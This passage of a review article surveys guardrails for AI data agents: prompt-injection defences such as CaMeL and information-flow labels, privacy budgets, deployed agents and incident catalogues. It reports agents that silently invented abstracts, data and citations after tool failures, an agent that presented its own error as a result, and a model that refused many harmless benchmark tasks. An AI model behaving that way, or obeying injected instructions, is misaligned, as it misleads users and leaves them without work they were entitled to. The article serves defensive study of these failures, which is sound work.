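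Current models would probably do better on typical runs, because the tested models date from 2025 and the benchmark left out runs on which four model judges fully agreed, which removed many easy cases. Still, recording where each value came from as the agent works seems safer than asking a model to reconstruct it later.

### What human reviewers can add

People also miss errors that look plausible. Zhang cites a study in which analysts overlooked such errors in AI-assisted analyses. In the experiment on immigration and welfare, an expert panel likewise found no major error in most of the agents' analyses. Even with the correct answers and worked solutions, the annotators of *AgentHallu* initially agreed on the faulty step in only 77.9% of cases.

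Some interfaces make people think before they accept a result, for example by asking them for their own answer first. Zhang reports that these designs reduce overreliance on AI but are less pleasant to use.

A reviewer's time is probably most useful at the start of a task, because only the user can decide what "waiting time" means. Zhang suggests that an agent should ask a question when it expects the answer to reduce errors enough to justify the interruption.

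If a reviewer at the end of a task needs two minutes to trace each claim to its source, checking all 1,000 claims in the example above would take about 33 hours. Checking only the 118 that the better checker blocked would take about four hours. The reviewer could then restore the 46 true claims among them, but would not find the eight false claims that got through.

A random sample of the released claims can at least reveal a bad checker. If 5.2% of the released claims are false, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one false claim. If only 0.9% are false, the sample has about a 40% chance of including none. The reviewer has to trace each sampled claim to its source, because an invented figure, such as a wait of 41 days, looks the same as a real one.

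## Trials of guardrails against leaks and misuse

Accuracy checks do not stop an agent from giving correct data to someone who should not have it. The guardrails in this section limit what an agent can read, where it can send data and how much its output reveals.

This section uses one invented request to explain all the trials. A finance manager asks a data agent to email the company's outside accountant a summary of March payroll by department. The agent can query a payroll table that holds each employee's name, department, salary and bank account. It can also send email and read the manager's inbox, where the accountant has described the format they want. The accountant should receive only department totals.

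The agent might add individual salaries to be helpful, or choose the wrong address. It might also follow instructions that someone has hidden in content it reads, an attack called prompt injection. A language model receives its user's request and the retrieved content as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which instructions come from the user. If a stranger's email includes an instruction to send the payroll table elsewhere, the agent may treat this as part of its task. Zhang counts hostile content among the faults that a data system can usually contain but not eliminate.

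### Limits enforced by the database

Access control determines what the agent can read. An administrator could give the agent a role that lets it read departments and salaries, but not names or bank accounts, and only in the March records. Access can also depend on why someone wants the data, so for "external reporting" the database might show only one total per department. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a data warehouse that generates such restricted views automatically and ties each access to a declared purpose. Purpose limits would achieve little if the agent could choose the purpose itself.

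The database rejects any query from the agent that includes a forbidden column. This check doesn't depend on the model, so it works even if planted instructions have taken over the agent.

The alternative is to describe the policy in the prompt and ask the model to obey it. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* measured how often this fails. The table gives the share of all test cases in which a model wrote a query that broke the policy. The databases become more complex from left to right.

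| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake-Arctic-R1-7B, a small SQL specialist | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

Violations became more common as queries joined more tables. Models sometimes followed the policy in their written reasoning and then produced a query that broke it. Newer models would probably do better, but a company that relied on the model alone would still have to accept some violations.

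Database enforcement would block all of these queries. It would not lower scores on the benchmark's main measure of usefulness, which already counts only queries that are both correct and permitted. GPT-5 wrote correct, permitted queries for 67.6%, 59.3% and 28.7% of the permitted requests on the three collections. However, a blocked query leaves the user without an answer, even when a different query would have been allowed, so telling the model the policy still makes sense as long as the database enforces it.

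Ordinary column access rules are too coarse for payroll data, because an agent that can read salaries to add them up can also list them. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) proposes rules that distinguish between displaying a column, filtering by it and using it in a calculation. An agent could then be allowed to total salaries but not display them. The total would still reveal a salary if a department had only one employee.

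### Labels that follow the data

Access control has no effect on where a value goes after the database releases it. Information-flow control labels data and blocks labelled data from reaching unauthorised destinations. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use labels with two parts: R, the set of people who may read the data, and t, the level of trust in its source. When an agent combines data, the result keeps only the readers that all the inputs share, and the lowest trust level:

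(R₁, t₁) combined with (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, the lower of t₁ and t₂)

The table applies this rule to the payroll request.

| Step | Who may read the result | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Read the payroll table | Finance, HR | High |
| Read the list of departments | All staff, the accountant | High |
| Join the two | Finance, HR | High |
| Read the accountant's email about the format | Finance, the accountant | Low |
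| Write the summary from all of these | Finance | Low |

The system then blocks the email, even if the summary contains only department totals, because the accountant is not among the summary's permitted readers. When a model combines several sources, nobody can yet reliably determine which source influenced which part of its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of everything the model read.

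To complete the request, someone has to define an exception, known as declassification. For example, the exception could let software release a department total to the accountant if the total covers at least five people.

*SPA* (2026) also rejects a tool call if any argument has too low a trust level. For example, the call would fail if the agent copied the recipient's address from a stranger's email. An address from the manager's request or the company's contact list would pass this check.

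Unless exceptions are allowed, restrictive labels spread to more and more of an agent's work, which researchers call label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They generated tasks with 20 tool calls, divided them among five agents and marked some calls as sensitive. With four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share of calls with a sensitive label by about five percentage points, compared with direct messages between the agents that needed each other's results.

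Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread of sensitive labels, but no arrangement prevented it. The simulation counts every call with a sensitive label as a loss, although a real policy would allow many of these calls. It therefore measures how far labels spread, not how many tasks would fail.

### Planning before reading

Labels spread more slowly if the model that plans the work never receives untrusted content. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes this approach, which splits the work between two models. CaMeL is the best-known example.

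In CaMeL, the planning model sees only the manager's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that queries the department totals, finds the accountant's note, has a second model lay out the summary, and emails the result to the accountant. The second model reads the inbox but can't call tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks any policies before each tool call. A planted instruction could distort the summary but couldn't add a step that sends the payroll table to someone else.

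Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A system using CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. An undefended system solved 84%.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) retested CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using five models and a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. CaMeL reduced task completion more than in the original test. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

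The few remaining attacks succeeded because one agent copied retrieved text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as its user's request. Keeping instructions and data separate between agents stopped these attacks but lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on where data could go, so their results measure only how well it protects the plan. Without them, CaMeL would not stop an agent from including individual salaries when no attacker was involved.

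CaMeL loses usefulness mainly because it must fix its plan before reading the data. If the accountant's note included a request for a separate overtime figure, the agent could add that query only if its program already allowed for it. In some of the maintenance tasks, an agent could not find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one. The fixed program continued with that data. So a defence against planted instructions can make an agent worse at detecting that it has the wrong data.

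AgentDojo understates this loss of usefulness, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks that all require a change of plan and include a useful instruction in the retrieved content, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks. With some filters that remove suspicious instructions, the agent completed almost none of the tasks, because the filters removed the useful instructions too.

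### Checking each tool call

A runtime policy check lets the agent change its plan but examines each tool call before it runs. For example, a payroll rule might allow an email to an outside address only if every figure in it comes from the department totals.

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records an agent's inputs and actions as rows in a database and traces the values in each new call back to those rows. If a call breaks a rule, the system blocks it, explains the problem and points the agent to permitted sources. Kravchenko and colleagues also offer the agent ways to repair a blocked call, such as obtaining approval or reading untrusted content in a separate, disposable session.

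*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) ties each approval to one exact request, including the recipient and the document version. If the agent changes the address after approval, the software that sends the email rejects the request.

| System | Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and colleagues | AgentDyn tasks, with Qwen3 235B | 0% | 61%, which is 6.5 points higher than without a defence |
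| Kravchenko and colleagues | 20 corporate workflows, with three models | 0%, against 30–39.5% under permissive policies | 88–90%, against 90–92.5% |
| Ma and Schmid | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o mini | 0.6%, against 31.5% without a defence | 60.8%, against 70.1% |

(The last row's completion rates come from runs without attacks.)

The feedback a guardrail gives an agent matters as much as blocking the action. When Summers and colleagues ended a task at its first violation, attacks still almost never succeeded, but task completion fell by 36.2 points instead of rising. A generic warning lowered completion by 10.5 points. Kravchenko and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5.6 Luna, which completed 88% of the corporate workflows with the full system and 35% without the suggested repairs.

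Before deciding whether to allow a call, Kravchenko and colleagues also add the label of the data that the tool is about to read. A check based only on what the agent has already read would find nothing sensitive and allow a single call that reads the payroll table and emails it.

These checks don't have to slow a database much. According to *Data Flow Control* (2026), recording the full origin of every query result can make queries from 20% to 10,000 times slower. The paper's system instead rewrites each query so that the database checks the rule while running the query. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports almost no slowdown from this approach in five database engines on a standard set of analytical queries.

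Writing the rules is harder. Summers and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 draft them for each task from the user's request and the tool descriptions, using examples that people had corrected. People then checked the drafts. Some rules were still too strict and lowered the completion rate of Kimi K2.5, which had done almost perfectly on those tasks without the rules. Li and colleagues also found that Progent, which limits what each tool may do, lost much of its usefulness when the agent had many tools, because precise permissions were hard to assign.

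The results in the table are probably better than a company would get at first. Summers and colleagues wrote their rules to fit the safety requirements of known benchmarks and relied on a language model to recognise planted instructions in text. Kravchenko and colleagues designed the corporate workflows themselves and recorded no successful attacks in 600 runs, but these were repeats of the same 20 workflows, so they are weaker evidence than 600 different tasks would be.

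Probably the payroll team would have to decide which totals an accountant may receive, and the security team would have to decide which outside addresses the agent may use. A model could draft the rules, but someone who understands the data should approve them.

### Hiding and replacing values

Another approach is to make the data less sensitive before the agent receives it. Redaction removes details, abstraction makes them less specific, and synthetic substitution replaces real records with invented ones with similar patterns.

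How much less useful the data becomes depends on the task. Removing names from the payroll table doesn't affect the accountant's work, because the accountant needs only totals. Replacing each salary with a band 20,000 wide does more damage. If the agent uses the middle of each band, every salary could be wrong by up to 10,000, and the total for ten people by up to 100,000. A synthetic table might show roughly how pay varies between departments, but an accountant couldn't use it to prepare accounts.

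Removing names may also protect people less than it appears to, since agents can often identify someone from the remaining details. Lahjouji and Colaco note that changing the data enough to protect it can also prevent the agent from completing its task.

Replacing sensitive data with a substitute that trusted software can reverse avoids some of this loss. In SecureClaw, Ma and Schmid store the data outside the agent, which receives only a reference code and a short summary. The payroll agent could ask to send the document "PAY_03" to the accountant but could not open it. Separate software would retrieve and send the document after approval.

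On AgentLeak, the benchmark of leaks between cooperating agents, this reduced the share of attacked runs with a leak from 94.0% to 3.2%. The test used an old model, GPT-4o mini, so the undefended rate may be high by current standards. The summary also reveals some information on purpose. An agent can't add up salaries that it knows only by a reference code, so the database would have to calculate the department totals first.

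### A privacy budget for statistics

Differential privacy limits what published statistics reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise. Take any two databases that differ only in that one of them includes a particular person's record. A method is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

P(result in S, from one database) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, from the other)

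A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including someone's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.11.

To apply this to payroll, the company could cap each person's monthly pay at 10,000 in the calculation, so that no one can change a total by more than that. The standard method then adds noise with an average size of 10,000 ÷ 0.1, or 100,000. For a company with 5,000 employees and a payroll of 25 million, this is an average error of 0.4%. For a department of ten people with a payroll of 50,000, the noise would on average be twice the true total.

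Publishing all the department totals together uses only 0.1 of the budget, because each employee belongs to one department. But if an agent asks 40 questions about the same employees at 0.1 each, it uses 4.0 under basic composition, the rule that adds up the budget used by each question. This raises the multiplier to about 55, which is weak protection. Keeping the total at 1.0 would limit each question to 0.025 and raise the average noise to 400,000.

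Lahjouji and Colaco describe an alternative that starts from the accuracy the user needs. If the accountant could accept an average error of 250,000, or 1% of the 25 million total, the query would need an ε of only 0.04.

Long sessions are hard to account for because the number of queries an agent will run is rarely known at the start. The agent may rerun a failed query or follow up on a surprising result. Rerunning a query with fresh noise uses more of the privacy budget, but reusing a saved answer does not. If the agent resumes the work next week, or a colleague's agent queries data on the same employees for the same reader, those queries should count against the same budget.

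The guarantee also covers only the answers produced with the method. If the agent sends one exact total or copies a salary from a document, that disclosure has no ε to add to the running total. Lahjouji and Colaco consider it an unsolved problem to combine a differential-privacy budget with access decisions and other protections in a single guarantee for the whole task.

### Training models to judge what to share

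Fixed rules can't anticipate every situation, so researchers also train models to judge whether sharing information fits the context. A well-trained payroll agent might leave out bank details even without a rule about them. Lahjouji and Colaco cite work that teaches this judgement through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions.

Training has had mixed measured effects on related abilities. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, further training on examples had only a limited effect on how often models broke access policies. Newer models seem better at resisting planted instructions. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks on undefended agents succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1 and in none with GPT-5.5. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training.

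Models can also refuse harmless tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 in the same test, perhaps because it recognised a benchmark about attacks. Defences trained into models have also failed against attackers who adapt. In a large public competition that Peters-Gill and colleagues cite, at least some attacks succeeded against every leading model.

Detailed instructions have a similar weakness. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that required the model to check identity and consent before it shared private information. Earlier attacks had extracted 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items, but new ones extracted 43.8% to 75.6%. Although the procedure was strict, the model decided when to apply it, and the attackers could influence that decision.

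Shim and colleagues moved this decision into software that checks every attempt to write or share. A language model still judges whether a proposed output reveals a protected record, but it sees only the record and the output, not the conversation. In their tests, the system leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence. They did not test it against prompt injection. Their results suggest that a model's judgement works better as one step in an enforced check than as the only safeguard.

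### Whether to adopt information-flow control first

Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced mechanism because, of those they reviewed, only it covers both compositional leakage and inference across a session. They base this recommendation on their judgement of what each mechanism can address, not on a trial that compared them.

The trials support the advice for agents that send data to other people. In benchmarks, systems that track data and check its destination have stopped nearly all attacks, and the better ones complete only slightly fewer tasks as a result. But the reason Lahjouji and Colaco give is weaker than the advice itself, because a label controls who may receive a value but doesn't limit what that person can work out from several values.

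The two payroll totals in the earlier example could both pass a label check, and the reader could still subtract one from the other. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) describes such combinations of permitted queries as a research challenge. Summers and colleagues check one action at a time and leave longer sequences to future work. Differential privacy accounts for repeated releases, but small departments may find the noise it adds unacceptable.

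Access control should still come first, because an agent can't leak data that it never receives. Lahjouji and Colaco also treat it as the primary control. For agents that send emails or share files, information-flow control seems the best next step. A company could start with its most sensitive tables and the tools that send data outside, which would limit label creep and the number of rules to write. For an agent that only publishes statistics, a leak through the statistics themselves is more likely, and differential privacy or a check on overlapping totals would address it.

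Most of these trials tested whether data reached the wrong recipient or whether an agent obeyed an attacker. They provide little evidence about misuse by people allowed to see the data. For example, the finance manager might ask the agent to use bank and salary records to guess which employees were in financial difficulty. If the result stayed within the finance department, a check on recipients would allow it. A label could also record the purpose for which the company collected the data, but the system would then need a trustworthy statement of each new request's purpose.

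## Observations and surveys of systems in use

*Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers OpenAI employees' questions about the company's data. It explains how the agent works and what the team changed as they developed it. The article also promotes the OpenAI products that the team used to build the agent, so it is a vendor's account as well as an engineering report.

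The company's data platform holds over 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets and has more than 3,500 users, though not all of them necessarily use the agent. VentureBeat, a technology news site that interviewed Tang, reported that thousands of employees use the agent every day. Two engineers built it in three months. The version that Xu, Suresh and Tang described in January 2026 ran on GPT-5.2.

With so much data, finding the right table can be the slowest part of an analysis. Many tables look alike, but only some include people who used a product without logging in. An agent that picked the wrong table could count its users accurately but still have the wrong group of people. To avoid this, the agent uses six sources of information.

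| Source | What the agent learns from it |
|---|---|
| Table records and past queries | Column names, which tables feed into others, and which ones people usually join |
| Notes by experts | What a table means and what is wrong with it |
| The code that produces each table | What the table leaves out and how often it changes |
| Company documents and messages | Product launches, faults and official definitions of measures |
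| Memory | Corrections from earlier conversations |
| Live queries | What a table contains now, if the other information is missing or out of date |

In one published example, a user asked why the use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, had dipped in December. The agent answered that a logging fault had caused an undercount since November 13, 2025. The table alone would have shown a fall in use, but the agent could recognise the error because it had access to the company's records of such faults. However, OpenAI chose this example, and the article does not show how often the agent misses such faults.

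### Permissions, defaults and substitutes

The agent has the same permissions as the user, so it can't open a table the user can't open. If the user lacks access, the agent either says so or falls back on another dataset the user is allowed to see.

The fallback protects the data, but it can produce an answer to a different question. Suppose a manager asks for average spending per customer but can only open the table of business customers. An average from that table would be permitted and correct for business customers, but probably much too high for customers overall. The climate agent that Kuznetsov and colleagues audited made the same kind of substitution when it lost access to a simulation.

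Vague questions cause a similar problem. The agent asks the user to clarify, but if it gets no reply, it makes an assumption and continues. For a question about business growth, it may use the last seven days or the last 30. Sales can rise over a month and fall in its final week, so the agent could report growth or decline depending on which period it uses.

Each answer comes with a summary of the agent's assumptions and steps, and with links to the query results. A careful reader could notice if the agent used a different table or time period than expected, but Xu, Suresh and Tang do not report how often people check. They show a query of more than 180 lines and acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether such a query joins the right tables. This would probably be even harder for the many users who work outside the data team.

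The agent also checks its progress, for example by investigating when a query returns no rows. This should catch some bad joins, but not those that count some customers twice.

OpenAI's team abandoned two early designs. It first gave the agent every available tool, but overlapping functions confused the agent, so the team removed some tools and merged others. It also dropped highly detailed instructions, which often misdirected the agent when a question differed slightly from the expected pattern. The agent now receives a goal and chooses its own steps. This is compatible with the climate experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which models also planned their own steps but could use only validated tools. Both results favour restricting an agent's tools over prescribing its steps, although OpenAI published no measurements of either change.

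### Tests without a published score

To test the agent, OpenAI's team collected questions about important measures and wrote a correct SQL query for each. The test software sends a question to the part of the agent that writes queries, runs the query it produces, and compares the query and its result with the correct ones. A model scores the match, allowing for harmless differences such as an extra column. The tests run continuously, so the team can see when a change makes the agent worse.

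Comparing the queries as well as the results should catch some wrong queries that happen to return the right number. But the questions concern measures the team already considered important, and these are probably better documented than most of the 70,000 datasets. The tests also don't check how the agent describes the results, so an agent that retrieved the right figures and described them wrongly would still pass.

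OpenAI does not report the agent's accuracy in this account. The only comparison of the agent with and without a feature measures speed on a single question, about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator. The agent took 1 minute and 22 seconds with memory, but without it was still working after more than 22 minutes. These times do not show whether memory made the answer more accurate.

Memory could also spread mistakes, because users can save a correction for everyone as well as for themselves, and one wrong correction could affect many colleagues' answers. Rerunning the question would not reveal the error, because each run would use the same memory. Users can edit saved memories, but someone first has to notice that one is wrong.

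ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* describes the agent as reliable across the company's data. That article and the one in VentureBeat both draw on interviews with Tang, so they add detail but not independent confirmation.

Even a published score would be hard to compare with another company's. Suppose the hospital agent delivers its table of 50 waiting times and 45 are right. Its accuracy is 90% if the hospital counts correct cells and 0% if it counts only tables with no errors. If the hospital counts complaints and nobody notices the five errors, the agent appears perfect. Rumiantsau and Fokeev published a comparison with and without written definitions, but it was a vendor's test on a retail database, not a record of use.

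### Invented abstracts at a workshop

*Agents for Everyone* (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of a silent failure in this kind of work. It describes a four-hour training workshop in April 2026 for curators of the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do in different species. Curators read scientific papers and record the findings in a standard form. The 37 participants learned to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for this work.

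In one exercise, the agent had a table of gene annotations, each with a paper's number in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The agent had to add the papers' abstracts, and the organisers expected it to look them up with a PubMed tool. Many participants noticed that the abstracts in their tables were plausible but not the real ones.

The organisers found the cause in the agents' logs. The PubMed tool sometimes failed to authenticate at the start of a session, perhaps because many people were using it at once. The agent then switched to another service, which returned truncated results. The agent filled in the missing text from its training data and did not tell the user. Carbon and colleagues call this "weak fallback", meaning that an agent switches to a worse method without reporting the change.

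This fits the laboratory finding that partial data often lead to fabrication. The workshop also shows how an agent can end up with partial data, because when the first tool failed, the agent tried a workaround that failed less visibly. A clear error from one tool therefore gives little protection if the agent can switch to another that cuts off its results without warning.

The on-screen messages also misled participants. Coding agents try different commands until one works, so error messages appeared often. Many participants mistook these for signs of serious problems when the agent was working normally. No message warned them about the invented abstracts.

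Carbon and colleagues normally combine two guardrails. Lookup tools let the agent retrieve a paper or a standard term instead of recalling it, and deterministic validators check the agent's output before it finishes a turn. The organisers left the validators out of the workshop for simplicity, thinking the lookup tools would be enough. They now advise taking particular care to guard against weak fallback when setting up an agent.

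They prefer using both guardrails based on experience, and do not report error rates with and without validators. The papers were real, so a validator that checked only whether each PubMed number existed would have accepted the invented abstracts. To catch them, a validator would have had to compare the text with PubMed's copy, and report a failure if it could not reach PubMed either.

The paper does not report how many abstracts were invented or how many participants missed them. The participants were also experts whom the organisers had asked to evaluate the agent's output, so they were probably more alert than people doing routine work.

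The last exercise, in which the agent could edit models of biological pathways, used a different safeguard. The organisers connected the agent to a test server instead of the live database, so any error that participants overlooked would have stayed on the test server. Curators could watch the agent's edits appear in their usual software. Of the 37 participants, 35 used the agent with this software, making over a thousand calls.

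### What developers report

Accounts of single systems can't show what most organisations do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build AI agents. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. The study ran from April to November 2025 and covered agents of all kinds, many of which work with company data.

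Respondents could skip questions, so some results rest on far fewer than 86 systems.

| Question | Systems | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who mainly uses the agent? | 67 | Employees 52%, outside customers 40%, other software 8% |
| How many steps does it run before a person intervenes? | 60 | Under five 47%, up to about ten 68% |
| How do developers check its outputs? | 31 | People 74%, another model 52%, fixed rules 42% |

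(Developers could choose more than one way of checking outputs.)

Errors have fewer chances to accumulate in short runs. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of ten-step runs contain no error. Anyone who intervenes also has less work to review. But a reviewer who sees only the final result could still miss a value the agent invented.

The interviews show a similar preference for control. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had set the sequence of steps in advance, which corresponds roughly to L2 on the autonomy scale. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. By contrast, OpenAI's data agent chooses its own steps.

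Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers for measuring accuracy. They relied on users' feedback, monitoring and trials that compared two versions. For the insurance agent, feedback can arrive much later, as a financial loss or a delayed approval. If an agent wrongly wrote 41 days for Eastmere and no patient or official complained, users' feedback would never reveal the error.

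Teams that used a model to judge answers always combined it with human review. In two cases, experts reviewed the model's low-confidence answers and a random sample of its high-confidence ones. The random sample could reveal errors that the model had missed.

In the survey, 38% of respondents chose technical performance, which includes reliability, as their main challenge, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. In the interviews, seven teams relied on expert review while they built their own tests, because existing tests did not cover their tasks. Five found that errors increased as tasks became more complex, especially when the agent combined different types of data. Five teams, including two of those that saw errors increase, had trouble fitting agents into older systems with security and compliance rules, which limited what the agents could do or where the teams could use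 them.

The figures for compliance and governance are low even though 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential information. Teams said they currently put answer quality ahead of security. They relied on measures such as read-only access and contracts that forbid model providers from training on their data. Read-only access prevents an agent from altering a patient's record, but not from copying it into an email. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the user, as OpenAI does.

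These results cover systems that made it into use. Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work, and 83% of those preferred the agent. But a team that preferred the alternative would probably have cancelled its agent, which would then not appear among the 86 systems.

Pan and colleagues also recruited through their professional networks, an AI conference, a meetup and an online course, so the respondents do not represent all developers. Some of the researchers work at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and both companies helped fund the study, as did Google and Amazon. The study is more independent than a company's article about its own product, but it still relies on developers' descriptions of their own systems. Pan and colleagues plan to audit deployed systems directly, which could reveal errors that developers don't know about.

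The limits on autonomy may have loosened since 2025 as models have improved. The study also can't show whether these limits work. Developers may impose the strictest limits on their least reliable agents, so comparing error rates between strict and permissive systems could mislead. A company could learn more by randomly assigning similar requests to two versions of the same agent, one with a guardrail and one without, and having experts trace a sample of answers to their sources.

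### Guardrails missing from published designs

Rahman and colleagues examined the designs of 45 data science agents instead of asking developers. They found that over 90% of the agents (at least 41) lack explicit trust and safety mechanisms, which they define broadly to include privacy, fairness, explanations, audit records and measures to prevent the misuse of tools.

This count reflects research more than business practice. Most of the agents run code in controlled notebooks and rarely connect to live databases, so their developers had less reason to add access controls. A count based on an agent's own design could also leave out protections that come from elsewhere, such as the permission rules that OpenAI's agent gets from the company's data platform.

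Companies would have to add the missing protection themselves, whether they adapt a published design or start from nothing. In the interviews, 17 of the 20 teams had written their own agent software instead of using a ready-made framework. The few agents that have an explicit mechanism are not necessarily safe, because the mechanism may fail.

### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a round of tests from October 2026 in which six models each tried 11 tasks. The tasks included writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and investigating AI data centres. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

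*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it, and someone would have had to find the mistakes, so the score does not mean that the models saved 65% of the work. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement, such as designing experiments and interpreting results.

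An agent can report its own error as a finding. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key result about what the models could do. Suppose a model would answer 80% of the questions correctly with enough room. If the 22% of runs without an answer were spread evenly across the questions and counted as wrong, its score would fall to about 62%. Checking the reported numbers against the log would not reveal the problem, because they would match.

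In November, Epoch published results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its benchmark index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees.

These tests are closer to real data work than most benchmarks, and Epoch makes none of the models. But they cover one organisation with its own standards, and the October results come from a single attempt at each task. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that models can already do makes the models more likely to fail all the rest, so the result does not mean that they can't do any of Epoch's work.

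Epoch's results are consistent with OpenAI's account of a useful data agent, because OpenAI's employees can interrupt their agent, correct it and ask again, while the models Epoch tested had to finish alone. An agent that gets most of an analysis right can save an expert time, but a user who can't recognise the remaining errors may be worse off.

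## Incident reports

The organisers of the Gene Ontology workshop read the agents' logs and found out why the abstracts were false. Kuznetsov and colleagues similarly investigated failures in four Earth-science systems that they developed between 2023 and 2026. They catalogued 28 incidents and traced many of the failures from the first fault to the wrong answer.

| System | What it does | Main records | Incidents |
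|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP-Forge | Analyses archives of climate simulations | 260 transcripts and an audit for invented content | 9 |
| ClimSight | Answers questions about local climate | Surviving logs, code changes and published answers | 9 |
| ClimSight's risk-analysis version | Assesses climate risks with several agents | At least 68 complete runs, plus reviews by a second model | 8 |
| PANGAEA-GPT | Finds and analyses datasets in the PANGAEA archive | 53 test runs and four annotated scenarios | 3 |

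(The last column adds up to 29 because one incident occurred in two systems.)

CMIP-Forge retrieves data, writes code and reviews its own results, which probably puts it near L3 on the autonomy scale. ClimSight seems closer to L2, because several of its incidents occurred in retrieval steps that people had programmed.

The catalogue includes incidents that someone recorded at the time or that the researchers could trace to a particular session, log, code change or published result. The researchers chose the entries to illustrate ways of failing, and they warn against calculating failure rates from them. ClimSight and CMIP-Forge each have nine incidents, but this doesn't show that they are equally reliable, because ClimSight has few formal logs. The entries also vary greatly in scale, from a single bad session to a defect that lasted more than two years.

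Each entry in the catalogue names a data requirement or guardrail that might have helped. Kuznetsov and colleagues use the catalogue to argue for better descriptions of data, so it may over-represent failures that these would prevent.

### After a failed download

CMIP-Forge once needed simulation data from a cloud archive. Every route it tried failed, and the last one ended at a billing page that required a person to pay. The agent then made up the missing data and continued. Someone noticed the fabrication when reading the final response.

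Agents in CMIP-Forge and the risk-analysis system also replaced missing data with random numbers and gave them variable names that resembled real simulation output. Later code could average or map these numbers without raising an error. The developers therefore added a rule to the software that checks agents' code before it runs, to block this substitution. Agents have since triggered the rule, so they evidently tried the substitution again. The developers do not report how often this happened or how many cases the rule missed.

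In one ClimSight session, climate data extraction failed and left an empty table. The system still wrote a fluent answer without using any simulation data, and it did not warn the user. Someone discovered the failure only by reading the session log.

Agents also filled gaps from memory. In one literature review, 7 of the 21 DOIs an agent cited had never appeared in its search results. In another case, an agent wrote that an inland city was "approximately 392 kilometres" from the coast, although the supplied data did not include that distance. The figure was roughly right, but readers could not tell it apart from the numbers taken from the data.

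### Empty results that look like findings

ClimSight looked up past natural disasters for a coastal city prone to storm surges, and the source returned an empty table. The source had failed to link its records to that location, but the table came with a message that no disasters had been recorded there. The system repeated this wording in its answers, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the city was safe. The agent did not invent anything, but it needed a warning that the source's coverage was incomplete and received none.

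A software update broke ClimSight's literature search, causing a similar failure. The program recorded each crash as an empty search, so the system reported that it had found no relevant documents and answered without them. A later review of the logs found 28 identical errors.

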